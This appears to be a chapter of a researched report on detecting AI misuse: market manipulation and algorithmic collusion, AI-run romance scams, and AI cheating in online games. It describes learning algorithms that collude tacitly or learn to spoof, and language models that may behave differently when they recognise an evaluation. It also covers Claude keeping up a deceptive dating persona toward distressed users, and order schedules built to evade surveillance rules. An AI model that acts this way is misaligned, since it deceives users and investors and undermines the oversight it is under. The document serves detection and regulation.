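Deliberately trading with oneself, known as wash trading, is a form of manipulation because it makes a market look busier than it is. But the models had legitimate tasks, and nobody had told them to fake activity. The alerts correctly identified the trades, but no malicious operator was behind any of them.

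With a gate in place, self-match alerts fell to zero because the gate rejects any order that would trade with another from the same account. The same can happen with spoofing alerts. One of the gates limited an account's waiting orders on each side to twice the usual quantity at the best price, while the rule for groups of orders needed three times that quantity to raise an alert, so no account behind that gate could trigger the rule. A broker's report of zero alerts would therefore reflect the gate's limit and would not show that its customers were honest or its detector accurate.

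### A detector with a perfect score

Nandi and colleagues then tested whether a deliberate manipulator could evade the rules. They asked Sonnet to design a schedule of orders that would do so, and it refused all 240 times. That result covers only one model and one wording of the request, and a manipulator doesn't need a language model. An ordinary search program found 24 schedules that set off no rules when each was run in 100 further sessions.

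These 2,400 sessions were then used to test two other detectors: a simple ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades, and a learned detector that combined seven measurements of each session.

| Detector | Searched sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other legitimate sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders and cancellations per trade | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
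| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

The learned detector's perfect score is limited evidence that it can catch manipulation in general, because its training examples came from the same family of schedules that the search program explored. It relied most on a trait that all of those schedules had and the legitimate traders lacked, so a manipulator without that trait might well escape detection. The schedules also lost money overall in the simulator, although the misleading orders reduced the losses by moving prices in the trader's favour.

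False alarms are a more practical problem. Nandi and colleagues set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag at most 5% of legitimate training sessions, and in the test it flagged 3% of legitimate sessions. All of these came from the large market maker, which replaces its orders often. The error rate can therefore be low on average across honest traders but high for those a market depends on most. If one session in 1,000 were manipulative, about 97% of alerts would be false even at the 3% average.

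### What controls cost honest traders

A false alert takes up a firm's time, but a gate can stop the firm from trading. In the language model sessions, the stricter gate reduced Sonnet's trading as a market maker by about 15%, measured by the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold. Of the gate's 89 rejections, only 16 were for self-matches, while 63 were for offering to trade at too many different prices, which is normal for a market maker.

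The one-sentence reminder reduced the number of alerts Sonnet set off without detectably reducing its trading. It had no measurable benefit for Haiku, which had rarely set off alerts in the first place, and Haiku traded almost three fewer lots per session with it.

Nandi and colleagues also measured how treating cancellations as suspicious affects legitimate traders. They blocked new orders from any account whose recent cancellations exceeded 90% of its accepted orders, once it had placed at least 20 orders. This reduced a simulated large market maker's trading volume by 9%. A tight limit on the size of waiting orders did more damage. It shut out large market makers almost entirely and reduced the share of its intended purchase that a gradual buyer completed by 20 percentage points. If real market makers withdrew in the same way, ordinary investors would probably pay for the protection through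 wider spreads.

An exchange can't use these figures to predict how much honest trading it would lose under a particular limit, because the simulated market had one asset and one account under study, the researchers set the thresholds themselves instead of taking them from regulation, and the same team designed both the strategies and the detectors. The figures are better evidence that a test of market surveillance should count lost honest trading as well as alerts.

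### Algorithms that learn to collude

The detectors described so far look at what one account does. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein describes two sets of simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, where the harm came from the combined behavior of several algorithms. Nobody had instructed the algorithms to collude or manipulate, and they could not communicate with each other.

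They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action in every situation. After each action it updates the relevant entry. In its standard form the update is:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + γ × best Q available next)

Here α is the weight on new experience and γ is the weight on future profit. If the old estimate is 50, the latest experience is worth 70 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 52. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest Q but sometimes tries another, less often as its estimates improve.

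In the first experiment, Q-learning algorithms acted as speculators who receive information about an asset's true value. They traded with a market maker, long-term investors and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. If every speculator trades aggressively on good news, their combined buying raises the price and reduces their profits. A cartel would earn more by agreeing to trade less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji compared the algorithms' profits with what speculators would earn by competing and by forming a cartel.

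Profits were well above the competitive level when the market had little noise or a lot, but not in between. With little noise, an algorithm could infer its rivals' behaviour from the price. The algorithms learned to hold back because if one traded too aggressively, it would push the price past a threshold, and the others would then trade aggressively too, leaving everyone with lower profits. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and human cartels can use it too.

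With a lot of noise, the price carried too little information for such a punishment to work. Instead, the algorithms had tried aggressive trades, lost money on some through bad luck, and given up on a strategy that would have been profitable in the long run. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both harm other investors in much the same way, by making trading more expensive and prices less informative.

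The second experiment used algorithms that could plan ahead. When the asset's value rose, they bought enough to push the price above that value, drew in traders who follow price trends, and sold as the price came back down. The algorithms arrived at this strategy separately, whereas human speculators have long carried it out by agreement.

Rules against spoofing would not catch the behaviour in either experiment, because neither requires a misleading order that the trader means to cancel. The price path in the second experiment would be visible, but prices also overshoot for ordinary reasons. The quiet collusion in the first experiment is harder for a regulator to detect, since each algorithm just trades less than it might. Dou, Goldstein and Ji could recognise it because they had calculated the competitive profit for their simulated market, but nobody knows that figure for a real market.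 A regulator might instead look for the punishment, by checking whether several firms repeatedly start trading aggressively just after one of them has done so, but those firms could also be reacting to the same news.

Such collusion would not be malicious deployment as long as the operators didn't know about it, but it could become so if an operator discovered what its algorithm was doing and kept it running for the profit.

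### Would real algorithms do the same?

Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets. A common objection to experiments is that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but a trading algorithm has no information about whether it is in one. This is true of a table of Q-values, so the objection doesn't apply there.

A larger problem is that the real market may differ from the simulated one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's own results changed with a single setting, the amount of noise. TradeGauntlet provides more direct evidence. Nandi and colleagues took schedules that had never set off an alert on simulated prices and replayed them on real price movements, and the ungated ones raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, depending on the assumptions. Real prices moved further and faster than the simulated ones, so identical orders had different consequences. The test used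 fixed schedules rather than Q-learners, so it doesn't refute Goldstein's findings, but it is a good reason not to assume that algorithms will behave the same way in a real market as in a simulation.

His argument also doesn't extend to language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, warns in its study *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that a model may sometimes comply because it recognises an evaluation.

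Goldstein says researchers can't properly look for collusion in market data because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The AFM found in 2023 that machine learning was already widespread in algorithmic trading, but firms can use machine learning to predict prices without letting it choose its own trading strategy. The simulations therefore show that collusion without communication is possible, but not how often it happens.

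Supervisors also mostly describe it as a risk. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explored how AI models might threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

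### Intent and effect in the law

Even if a regulator finds a manipulative pattern, the law may require proof that someone intended it. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it illegal to place an order on a futures market while intending to cancel it before it trades, a practice known as spoofing. That intent distinguishes spoofing from a market maker's ordinary cancellations, but order records can only suggest it.

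Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone intended this. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Separate EU rules on criminal penalties do require intent.

The difference matters most for algorithms that learn. The AFM describes a program built to sell that learns, by trial and error, that it gets a better price if it places buy orders first. The program has learned to spoof without any concept of misleading anybody, and its owner may never have considered spoofing. An American prosecutor would have to prove intent in a person who built or ran it. Coscia's programmer could testify about the instructions Coscia gave him, but in this case nobody gave such instructions.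 European regulators could act on the misleading orders alone, though they would still have to distinguish those orders from honest ones. Under that approach, a firm can break the rules by accident, so a proven breach doesn't prove that the deployment was malicious.

Collusion is harder to police, whether the law looks for intent or for misleading signals. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally wanted evidence of communication or intent before acting, and suggests this may have to change for algorithms. But a law based on misleading signals might not easily cover collusion either, because a trader who holds back sends no obviously false signal.

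Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people may be unable, even in principle, to translate an AI agent's decision rule into human concepts or to verify its objectives from outside. If so, inspecting the model would not reveal intent. A regulator could still learn something by running the model in a test market and changing one thing at a time, such as whether other traders react to its orders. If the model placed large buy orders before selling only when others reacted to them, that would be strong evidence that the orders' purpose was to provoke the reaction. The test would not show what the model's owner knew.

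### Algorithm identifiers and audit trails

EU regulators have some of the data that Goldstein lacks. Investment firms must report their completed trades by the end of the next working day, and each report includes a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that carried it out. Cancelled orders don't appear in these reports, but exchanges record them with the same kinds of codes, and regulators can request those records.

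An identifier lets an investigator separate one algorithm's orders from the rest of a large firm's trading. If a suspicious pattern always comes from the same algorithm, the investigator knows which code to ask for and whose approval to look up. But each firm chooses its own identifiers, so two firms running the same supplier's software will report different ones. The identifier also doesn't show what the algorithm does or whether it learns. The AFM points out that a self-learning system can change its behaviour while its underlying code stays the same. One identifier may then cover quite different behaviour at different times.

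Language models also make manipulation harder to detect. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, observe that order records still show what an agent ordered but no longer show why. A conventional program's logic is written in its code, but the reason a language model gives for a trade may not be what produced it. Ren and colleagues reviewed existing studies of such agents and found none that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

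If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider's logs may contain an instruction to create false demand. That would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than any pattern of cancelled orders, but the exchange wouldn't see it, because the provider holds the logs.

EU rules known as RTS 6 already require firms to test and monitor their trading algorithms and to keep records of what the algorithms do. The AFM wants firms that use self-learning models to document each version, when they retrained it, any change to its objective and every human intervention. With such records, an investigator could check whether suspicious orders began after someone changed the objective from low trading costs to short-term profit, and who approved the change.

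Replaying the decision would be a useful further check, but it may not be possible. Ren and colleagues warn that language model agents don't reliably make the same decision twice on identical inputs, and that a supplier may have updated the model since the trade. A firm that wants to be able to explain an order later therefore has to save the inputs, instructions and model version when it places the order.

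## How can scams run with AI be detected?

No single company sees every step of a scam. A scammer may find a target through an advert, write to them on a dating app, move to a private messenger and collect the money through a bank account in someone else's name. OpenAI divides scams into three stages: the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (extracting money). AI can help with all three, and each stage gives somebody a chance to notice the scam.

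### The conversation

Most of the work in a romance scam is ordinary chat. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and built trust, and senior staff took over to ask for money. Interviewees said the gangs already used language models widely.

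In an experiment, 22 people chatted for a week with a human and an AI agent, believing both to be human. They did what the AI agent asked 46% of the time and what the human asked 18% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a scam gang would lose little by automating the chat.

Gressel and colleagues also ran romance scam dialogues through three widely used content filters, which detected 0.0% of them. The filters look for content such as hate speech and threats, which a message asking how someone slept doesn't contain. This shows that such filters are unsuited to detecting romance scams. A detector trained on whole scam conversations might do much better.

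Dating apps can often see only the beginning of a scam, because scammers soon move promising targets to encrypted messengers. After that, only the scammer, the victim and perhaps the provider of the scammer's AI model can read the conversation. Victims can ask for a second opinion, but this only helps those who already have doubts. OpenAI has seen many people use its models to check whether something is a scam.

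### A network of fake dating apps

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Chinese app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the users on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

Users, mainly in the United States, swiped through profiles that included about three AI personas for every real person. The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, so a suspicious user who asked for a video call might get one. Matches and messages used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app, so the studio made money from the conversations without having to ask users for their savings.

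Models from several companies had separate roles. Claude ran the personas and wrote about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. A smaller model from another provider suggested three replies at a time for the gig workers to choose from and scored faces for attractiveness. An image-editing model made profile pictures. The provider of the smaller model would have seen only short suggested replies and photographs to score.

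Even Anthropic could not have recognised the fraud from one exchange. Claude's instructions resembled those for a companion or role-play app, where users know they are talking to an AI. The same flirtatious reply would be deceptive on an app that promises real people, but neither that promise nor the coins appeared in the conversation. The instructions did tell the personas never to admit that they were automated. That is a warning sign, though a role-play app might also tell its characters to stay in role.

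In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the replies might have flagged those exchanges.

Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the operation. Its account draws on developer documentation, servers the operation used, and software that faked likes and visitors and tracked which users suspected a bot. The studio had also built its apps with Claude, so its programming sessions may well have exposed a scam that was hidden in the chats. An investigator could then check the apps' advertising, which promised real people, against the traffic coming from Claude.

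Anthropic banned the accounts, many of which the studio had obtained through resellers, and alerted the other AI companies. It also gave details to Apple and Google, because the apps hid some of their features from app-store reviewers.

### What scammers tell the model

The Cambodian romance scam mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", was easier for the provider to recognise. It began with social media adverts for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT steered him to a fake dating platform. A "mentor" on the platform pressed him to pay for increasingly expensive "missions", such as a hotel deposit, leading up to a final payment that the scammers called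 "the kill".

The scammers also used ChatGPT to manage their operation. They asked it for daily reports listing each target, the staff assigned to him and the estimated value of his "kill". One user, asking for tax advice, gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI doesn't say which clue it noticed first, but the reports help distinguish a scam from legitimate writing, since a novelist or a marketing firm would have little use for them. A gang that used AI only to write love letters would leave much less evidence.

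Tracing an account to a person doesn't settle who is responsible for a scam, because the person typing may also be a victim. In the network that OpenAI investigated after the WhatsApp lead, users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

### Fake people at account opening

Scammers need somewhere to receive money, and some open accounts in the name of a person who doesn't exist. Such a synthetic identity may be entirely invented or mix invented details with a real person's. AI can generate the face and the documents.

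A bank that opens accounts online typically checks the applicant's identity document for signs of forgery and compares its details with other records. Software then converts the document's photo and a new selfie into lists of numbers, and accepts the applicant if the lists are similar enough. A liveness check looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera. Honest customers who have aged or grown a beard can fail the photo comparison.

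In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the fraud-detection vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that synthetic identities and "selfie injections", in which a fabricated image replaces the camera's view, get past identity checks, but they don't say how often. In June 2025 OpenAI described fake job applicants with tools that could defeat live-video identity checks, but also gave no success rate. A bank would need error rates measured on recent fakes to judge such a check.

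Loss figures are a poor substitute. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports that British losses from ID fraud fell by 12% in 2025, to £54 million, and credits better prevention, though FICO also sells fraud software. If a romance scam victim sends savings to an account opened with a fake identity, the loss may count as romance fraud rather than ID fraud.

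Account applications are still one of the best places to look for synthetic media, because honest applicants have almost no reason to submit an artificial face. On a dating app, an AI-polished message is only weak evidence of fraud, because shy people also use AI to help write their messages.

Simpler checks, such as looking up a licence, can expose some fake identities without establishing whether AI was used. In "False Witness", another scam in OpenAI's February report, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims, and used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar membership card. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses didn't appear to exist.

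### Cloned voices and faces

Some banks recognise telephone customers by comparing their voices with a stored sample. Kurshan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes & Detection* that software could clone a voice from a few seconds of recording, and found that banks were still using voice recognition as one of several checks. Detection software looks for traces left by speech generators, but a poor phone line can obscure them. People are also bad at detecting generated speech, as the listening study mentioned earlier found.

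Video can contain more clues. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or a cough was heard but the applicant didn't visibly move. A bad connection can cause similar mismatches, and better fakes will have fewer of them.

Calling back on a known number removes the need to judge whether a voice is real. It works for a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for bail money and for an accountant whose boss seems to want an urgent transfer, whether the voice is an AI clone or a good human imitation. Victims in the United States reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

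In Britain, losses from impersonation scams and from CEO fraud, in which someone poses as the boss, fell to record lows that year. UK Finance credits prevention and customer education. Voice cloning has evidently not overwhelmed those defences, although the figures don't show how many of the scams used it.

### The transfer

When a customer makes a payment, the bank's software scores it for fraud risk before the money leaves. The score may depend on how the amount compares with the customer's usual payments, whether they have paid this recipient before, which device they are using and how they type. If the score is above a threshold, the bank can show a warning, call the customer, or delay or refuse the payment.

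Information about the recipient is often the most useful. A payment of £8,000 to a new recipient may be for a used car, but that is much less likely if the receiving account is three weeks old, has taken money from 12 strangers and has sent it on within minutes each time.

Banks are good at stopping unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment. In 2025 British banks prevented £1.68 billion of it and lost £703 million, so they stopped about 70p of every £1 attempted. This is a detection rate by value and does not measure how many honest payments they held up.

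In authorised push payment fraud, the scammer persuades the customer to make the payment, so the device, the password and the voice on the phone are all genuine. Losses from this fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that romance fraud losses rose by 23% to £39.2 million and investment fraud losses by 40% to £221.5 million. Smaller payments may also make scams harder to detect. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments made through apps that connect to a bank account, found more cases but a lower average loss, £676, in early 2026.

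A single bank sees only part of the money's route. *Project Hertha*, from the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether the operator of a payment system, which moves money between banks, could help find illicit accounts. In simulated data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system alone found 39%. When banks also used the payment system's findings, they found 12% more than they otherwise would have. If that means 12% more than the 44%, the total is about 49%, and about half the illicit accounts still went undetected. The improvement was 26% for criminal behaviour that was new to the detectors.

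BIS also found that the algorithms worked far better when trained on confirmed past cases. Banks therefore had to report whether each alert was correct. Payment Expert (2025) reported that false positives increased without that feedback.

Speed matters once a victim has sent money, because banks can sometimes still freeze the payment. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and secured $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. The amount secured was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

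Investigators can sometimes detect a scam from the payments alone, without finding out whether AI wrote the emails. In March 2025, a Missouri pensioner completing a property deal wired $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of another scam.

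Complaints can also lead investigators to people who don't yet know they are being scammed. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up warned 3,780 people that they were caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them had not realised it. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million.

### Is it better to watch the money?

None of these payment checks needs to know whether a scammer used AI, which is fortunate, because official figures are a poor guide to how many do. According to PPC Land, the FBI's 2025 report was its first to separate out losses from complaints that refer to AI:

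| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints referring to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints, including other crimes | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

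Victims often can't tell whether a program wrote to them, so the true shares are probably higher. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and the 2% for romance scams is hard to reconcile with what insiders told Gressel and colleagues. But the shares might also include complaints about fake "AI trading" products, even if people ran the whole scam. A bank that acted only when it could prove AI was involved would miss most of the losses.

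For large transfers, monitoring payments looks like the better approach. It catches scams run by people as well as by AI, and it doesn't go out of date when voice generators improve. However, no published comparison tests both methods on the same scams. Payment monitoring also usually works late, after a victim may have spent months in a false relationship. Cryptocurrency makes monitoring harder, because a victim may first buy the currency from a legitimate exchange, which looks like an ordinary purchase to the bank. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

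GTG-15001 is the clearest counterexample. A bank would have seen small purchases from a dating app, made willingly by customers who received the messages they had paid for. The purchases were part of a fraud because a program was writing most of the messages. Detecting the fraud therefore required discovering that AI was involved, which Anthropic was much better placed to do than any bank.

Adverts and social media accounts offer an earlier chance to intervene. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised push payment fraud begins online and another 17% through phone networks, and it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. It has an interest in making this case because it represents the banks, which currently have to reimburse most victims. But it also has some evidence that cooperation helps. When it shared intelligence with one major platform in a test, the platform's detection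 of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%.

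## How do game operators detect AI players?

Game operators have an advantage over banks and dating apps because every move in an online game passes through their own servers, so they can replay a suspicious match in full. The harm they want to prevent depends on the game. Poker bots take money from people who believe they are playing against other people. In chess and shooting games, cheats spoil the contest and sometimes win prizes. In online role-playing games, bots "farm" valuable items day and night for their owners to sell for cash.

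Many games permit some automation. Chess players study their finished games with engines, which are programs that calculate the best moves. The chess site Lichess also lets programs compete under accounts labelled as bots. The rules are less settled elsewhere. In October 2025, the poker site CoinPoker acted against players who used software to choose their seats, though Card Player reports that most players don't consider this outright cheating.

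Operators look for play that matches a strong engine's choices too closely, movement or timing unlike a person's, and traces of forbidden software on the player's device.

### Matching the engine

Chess engines play far better than any human, so a player can cheat by copying their moves. The standard test, developed by the computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan, compares how often a player chose the engine's top-ranked move with how often an honest player of the same rating would. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (2025), Regan puts the expected share at 39% for a player rated 1400, a modest club player, and 61% for one rated 2800, among the best in the world.

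Suppose an honest player with a certain rating should match the engine on 55% of moves, but this player matches it on 64% of 300 moves. That is 192 matches, when we would expect 165. If each move is like an independent toss of a weighted coin, the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) is √(300 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 8.6 matches. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the result and the expectation:

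z = (192 − 165) / 8.6 ≈ 3.1

About 9 in 10,000 honest players would score this high by chance, so an operator that screened 10 million of them would flag nearly 9,000. A longer record helps, because luck tends to even out. If the player kept up the same 64% over 600 moves, z would rise to 4.4, which only about 1 honest player in 200,000 would reach.

The example treats all positions alike, but some moves are obvious and almost everyone finds them. Regan's full test instead estimates the probability, p, that a player of a given rating would match the engine in each position. The formula becomes:

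z = (matches − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

The full test also measures how often the player chose a move as good as the engine's top-rated move, and how much value the player's moves lost on average. It then combines the three results into a single z-score.

This analysis takes hours per game, so officials start with a faster screening test based on broad averages. According to Regan, the full test most often finds that the player simply faced positions where the best move was clearer than usual. He doesn't allow the screening score to be used as a verdict. In 2023 his screening gave an extreme score to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points from nine games.

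Screening can also correct mistakes made by accusers. An engine's top choice can change as it calculates, and a suspicious opponent may count a match if the player's move was the top choice at any point. Opponents may also pick out the stretch of a game that looks most like engine play. Regan's test instead runs the engine for a fixed amount of computation and by default counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

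### From a z-score to a verdict

The international chess federation, FIDE, currently approves only Regan's method. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since November 2024, set these thresholds:

| Evidence | Minimum z-score | Honest players who would reach it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, online chess | 4.25 | About 1 in 94,000 |
| Statistics alone, over-the-board chess | 5.00 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
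| Statistics supporting other evidence | 2.50 | About 1 in 160 |

The fair-play changes that FIDE's Council approved in 2025 concerned separate rules on definitions, finances and titles.

When a player's statistical result exceeds the relevant threshold for acting on statistics alone, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut this. The threshold is lower online because cheating is more common there. Regan estimates that 1 to 2% of online players cheat, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in person. Even if every cheat had a z-score of at least 3.1, a player who reached that score would have only about a 10% chance of being a cheat at an in-person tournament, but a 96% chance online if 2% of players there cheat. These percentages depend on estimates of how common cheating is, and nobody can check those estimates directly.

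The player in the example would not meet either threshold for a case based on statistics alone, so FIDE would need other evidence, such as video or a hidden phone. A panel of up to three people examines the physical and statistical evidence and may ask grandmasters for their opinion. FIDE's Fair Play Commission then votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it claims only that somebody is playing too well for their rating.

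Physical evidence can decide a case. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* reports the punishment of a player allegedly caught using a phone at the Spanish team championship. FIDE suspended one year of the ban.

Weak statistics can seriously harm the people they implicate. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, spent about two years publishing figures about players he considered suspicious, based on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises reviews by Regan and other experts, who considered the accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of cheating and urged great care with streaks. A player who wins 95% of games against weaker opponents has about a 10% chance of winning any given run of 45 games, and some players complete thousands of games online. One of the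 experts applied Kramnik's parameters to 50 leading players and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation.

David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Kramnik argued that publishing accurate statistics isn't an accusation and that he isn't responsible for how others interpret them. In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026). He could still appeal.

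Even a sound z-score omits useful information, because it adds up matches without regard to their order. Honest players usually make more mistakes in difficult positions, so accuracy that improves when the game becomes difficult is suspicious. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that tracks difficulty and accuracy through the game. In simulations, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats but hardly any subtle ones. It still needs testing on real players, some of whom may concentrate harder in difficult positions.

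Turk and Polson's method also limits the false alarms that build up when officials retest a player after every round. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and, for an honest player, does not rise on average. Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest player's score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however often officials check it. This guarantee requires an accurate model of honest play.

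### Poker bots and item farms

A poker operator can look for bots by checking for accounts that make similar decisions, since a bot farm may run one program on many accounts. Looking for superhuman play isn't enough, because a bot can make money without playing brilliantly. Suppose the operator measures how often each account chooses to play a hand. Over 10,000 hands, luck will usually move that figure by less than one percentage point, whereas people's habits can differ by ten points or more. If dozens of accounts closely match on this and many other measures, they may well be running the same program.

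Serious human players may learn the same habits by studying with solvers, programs that calculate strong poker strategies. An operator should therefore also check whether the accounts share devices, play implausibly long sessions or send their winnings to the same person.

European Business Magazine reports that Martin Zamani used social media to expose a bot farm in January 2026. Within hours, one poker operator had banned 98 linked accounts, and it redistributed $156,446 to affected players. The speed suggests the operator could check the accounts quickly once it had a lead, but raises the question of why they were still playing.

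In another investigation, a player known as Bob reported about 130 suspected bots to the poker site WPT Global, which eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated funds. According to Poker Academy, Bob received a reward of about $3.85 per bot but no compensation for his losses, and a company representative said refunds typically took at least three months. We don't have an error rate for either case, so we don't know how many honest players such investigations wrongly accuse.

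Bots on item farms may follow the same route for 20 hours a day and pass what they collect to a few accounts that sell it. An operator can trace those transfers much as a bank traces payments, but a group of friends might produce a similar pattern by giving their items to one member to look after.

### Aim that doesn't look human

In a shooting game, an aimbot automatically aims the player's weapon at opponents, and a wallhack shows opponents through walls. Some aimbots use AI to recognise figures on the screen, while others are ordinary programs that read the game's data. Both kinds can produce unusual movement.

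Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026), in *XGuardian*, built a detector that studies recordings of matches after they finish. It works in five steps:

1. It finds each moment when the player killed an opponent and extracts about 1.5 seconds of aiming around it.
2. It calculates the speed and acceleration of the player's aim and how sharply the aim changed direction.
3. A neural network looks for suspicious patterns in short, overlapping pieces of that movement.
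4. A second model combines the results from all the player's kills and classifies the player as a cheat or not.
5. An explanation tool shows a human reviewer which moments and measurements contributed most to the result.

Unusually still aim can suggest cheating as much as a sudden jerk can. A player with a wallhack may aim at an empty doorway and wait for an opponent they can see through the wall to walk through it.

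Zhang and colleagues tested the cheat detector XGuardian on 2,903 real Counter-Strike 2 matches from the gaming platform 5EPlay, with 5,486 players, 350 of whom human checkers had labelled as cheats. The abstract reports up to 90.7% "recall" and a 4.1% "false positive rate", but both figures are based on averages across cheats and honest players, weighted by the size of each group. Recall averaged this way is the same as overall accuracy, and the "false positive rate" is 1 minus the averaged precision. XGuardian's mean accuracy was 88.4%, lower than the roughly 94% that a detector would have scored by never flagging anybody.

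The published averages and the number of cheats in the main test set imply that XGuardian caught about 96 of 127 cheats (76%) and wrongly flagged about 178 of 1,754 honest players (10%). Only about 35% of the players it flagged were cheats. The same calculation gives detection rates from about 30% to 93% across six tests in which Zhang and colleagues used different parts of the data for training and testing. XGuardian may be useful for choosing which matches people should review, but it is far too inaccurate to ban players by itself.

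Zhang and colleagues also consider human review necessary before a ban. They asked four experienced reviewers to judge six cases each, including two honest players whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged. The reviewers made one mistake in 24 decisions, when one condemned an honest player without seeing XGuardian's explanation. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. XGuardian can't assess players who make no kills, or detect forms of cheating that don't affect aim.

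A more accurate detector can flag more honest players as cheats. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection using Deep learning* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple model with one that follows the sequence of a player's movements. The simple model was more accurate overall (96.2% against 88.6%) but had a higher false positive rate (2.68% against 0.97%).

Valve, which makes Counter-Strike, had a similar system running at scale by 2018. Its VACnet examined sequences of 140 shots and sent suspicious cases to experienced players, who watched the recordings and voted. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports that these reviewers convicted 80–95% of VACnet's suspects but only 15–30% of those reported by other players. VACnet also learned from the reviewers' verdicts, which kept it up to date but could have led it to repeat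 their mistakes.

### Bans and wrongful bans

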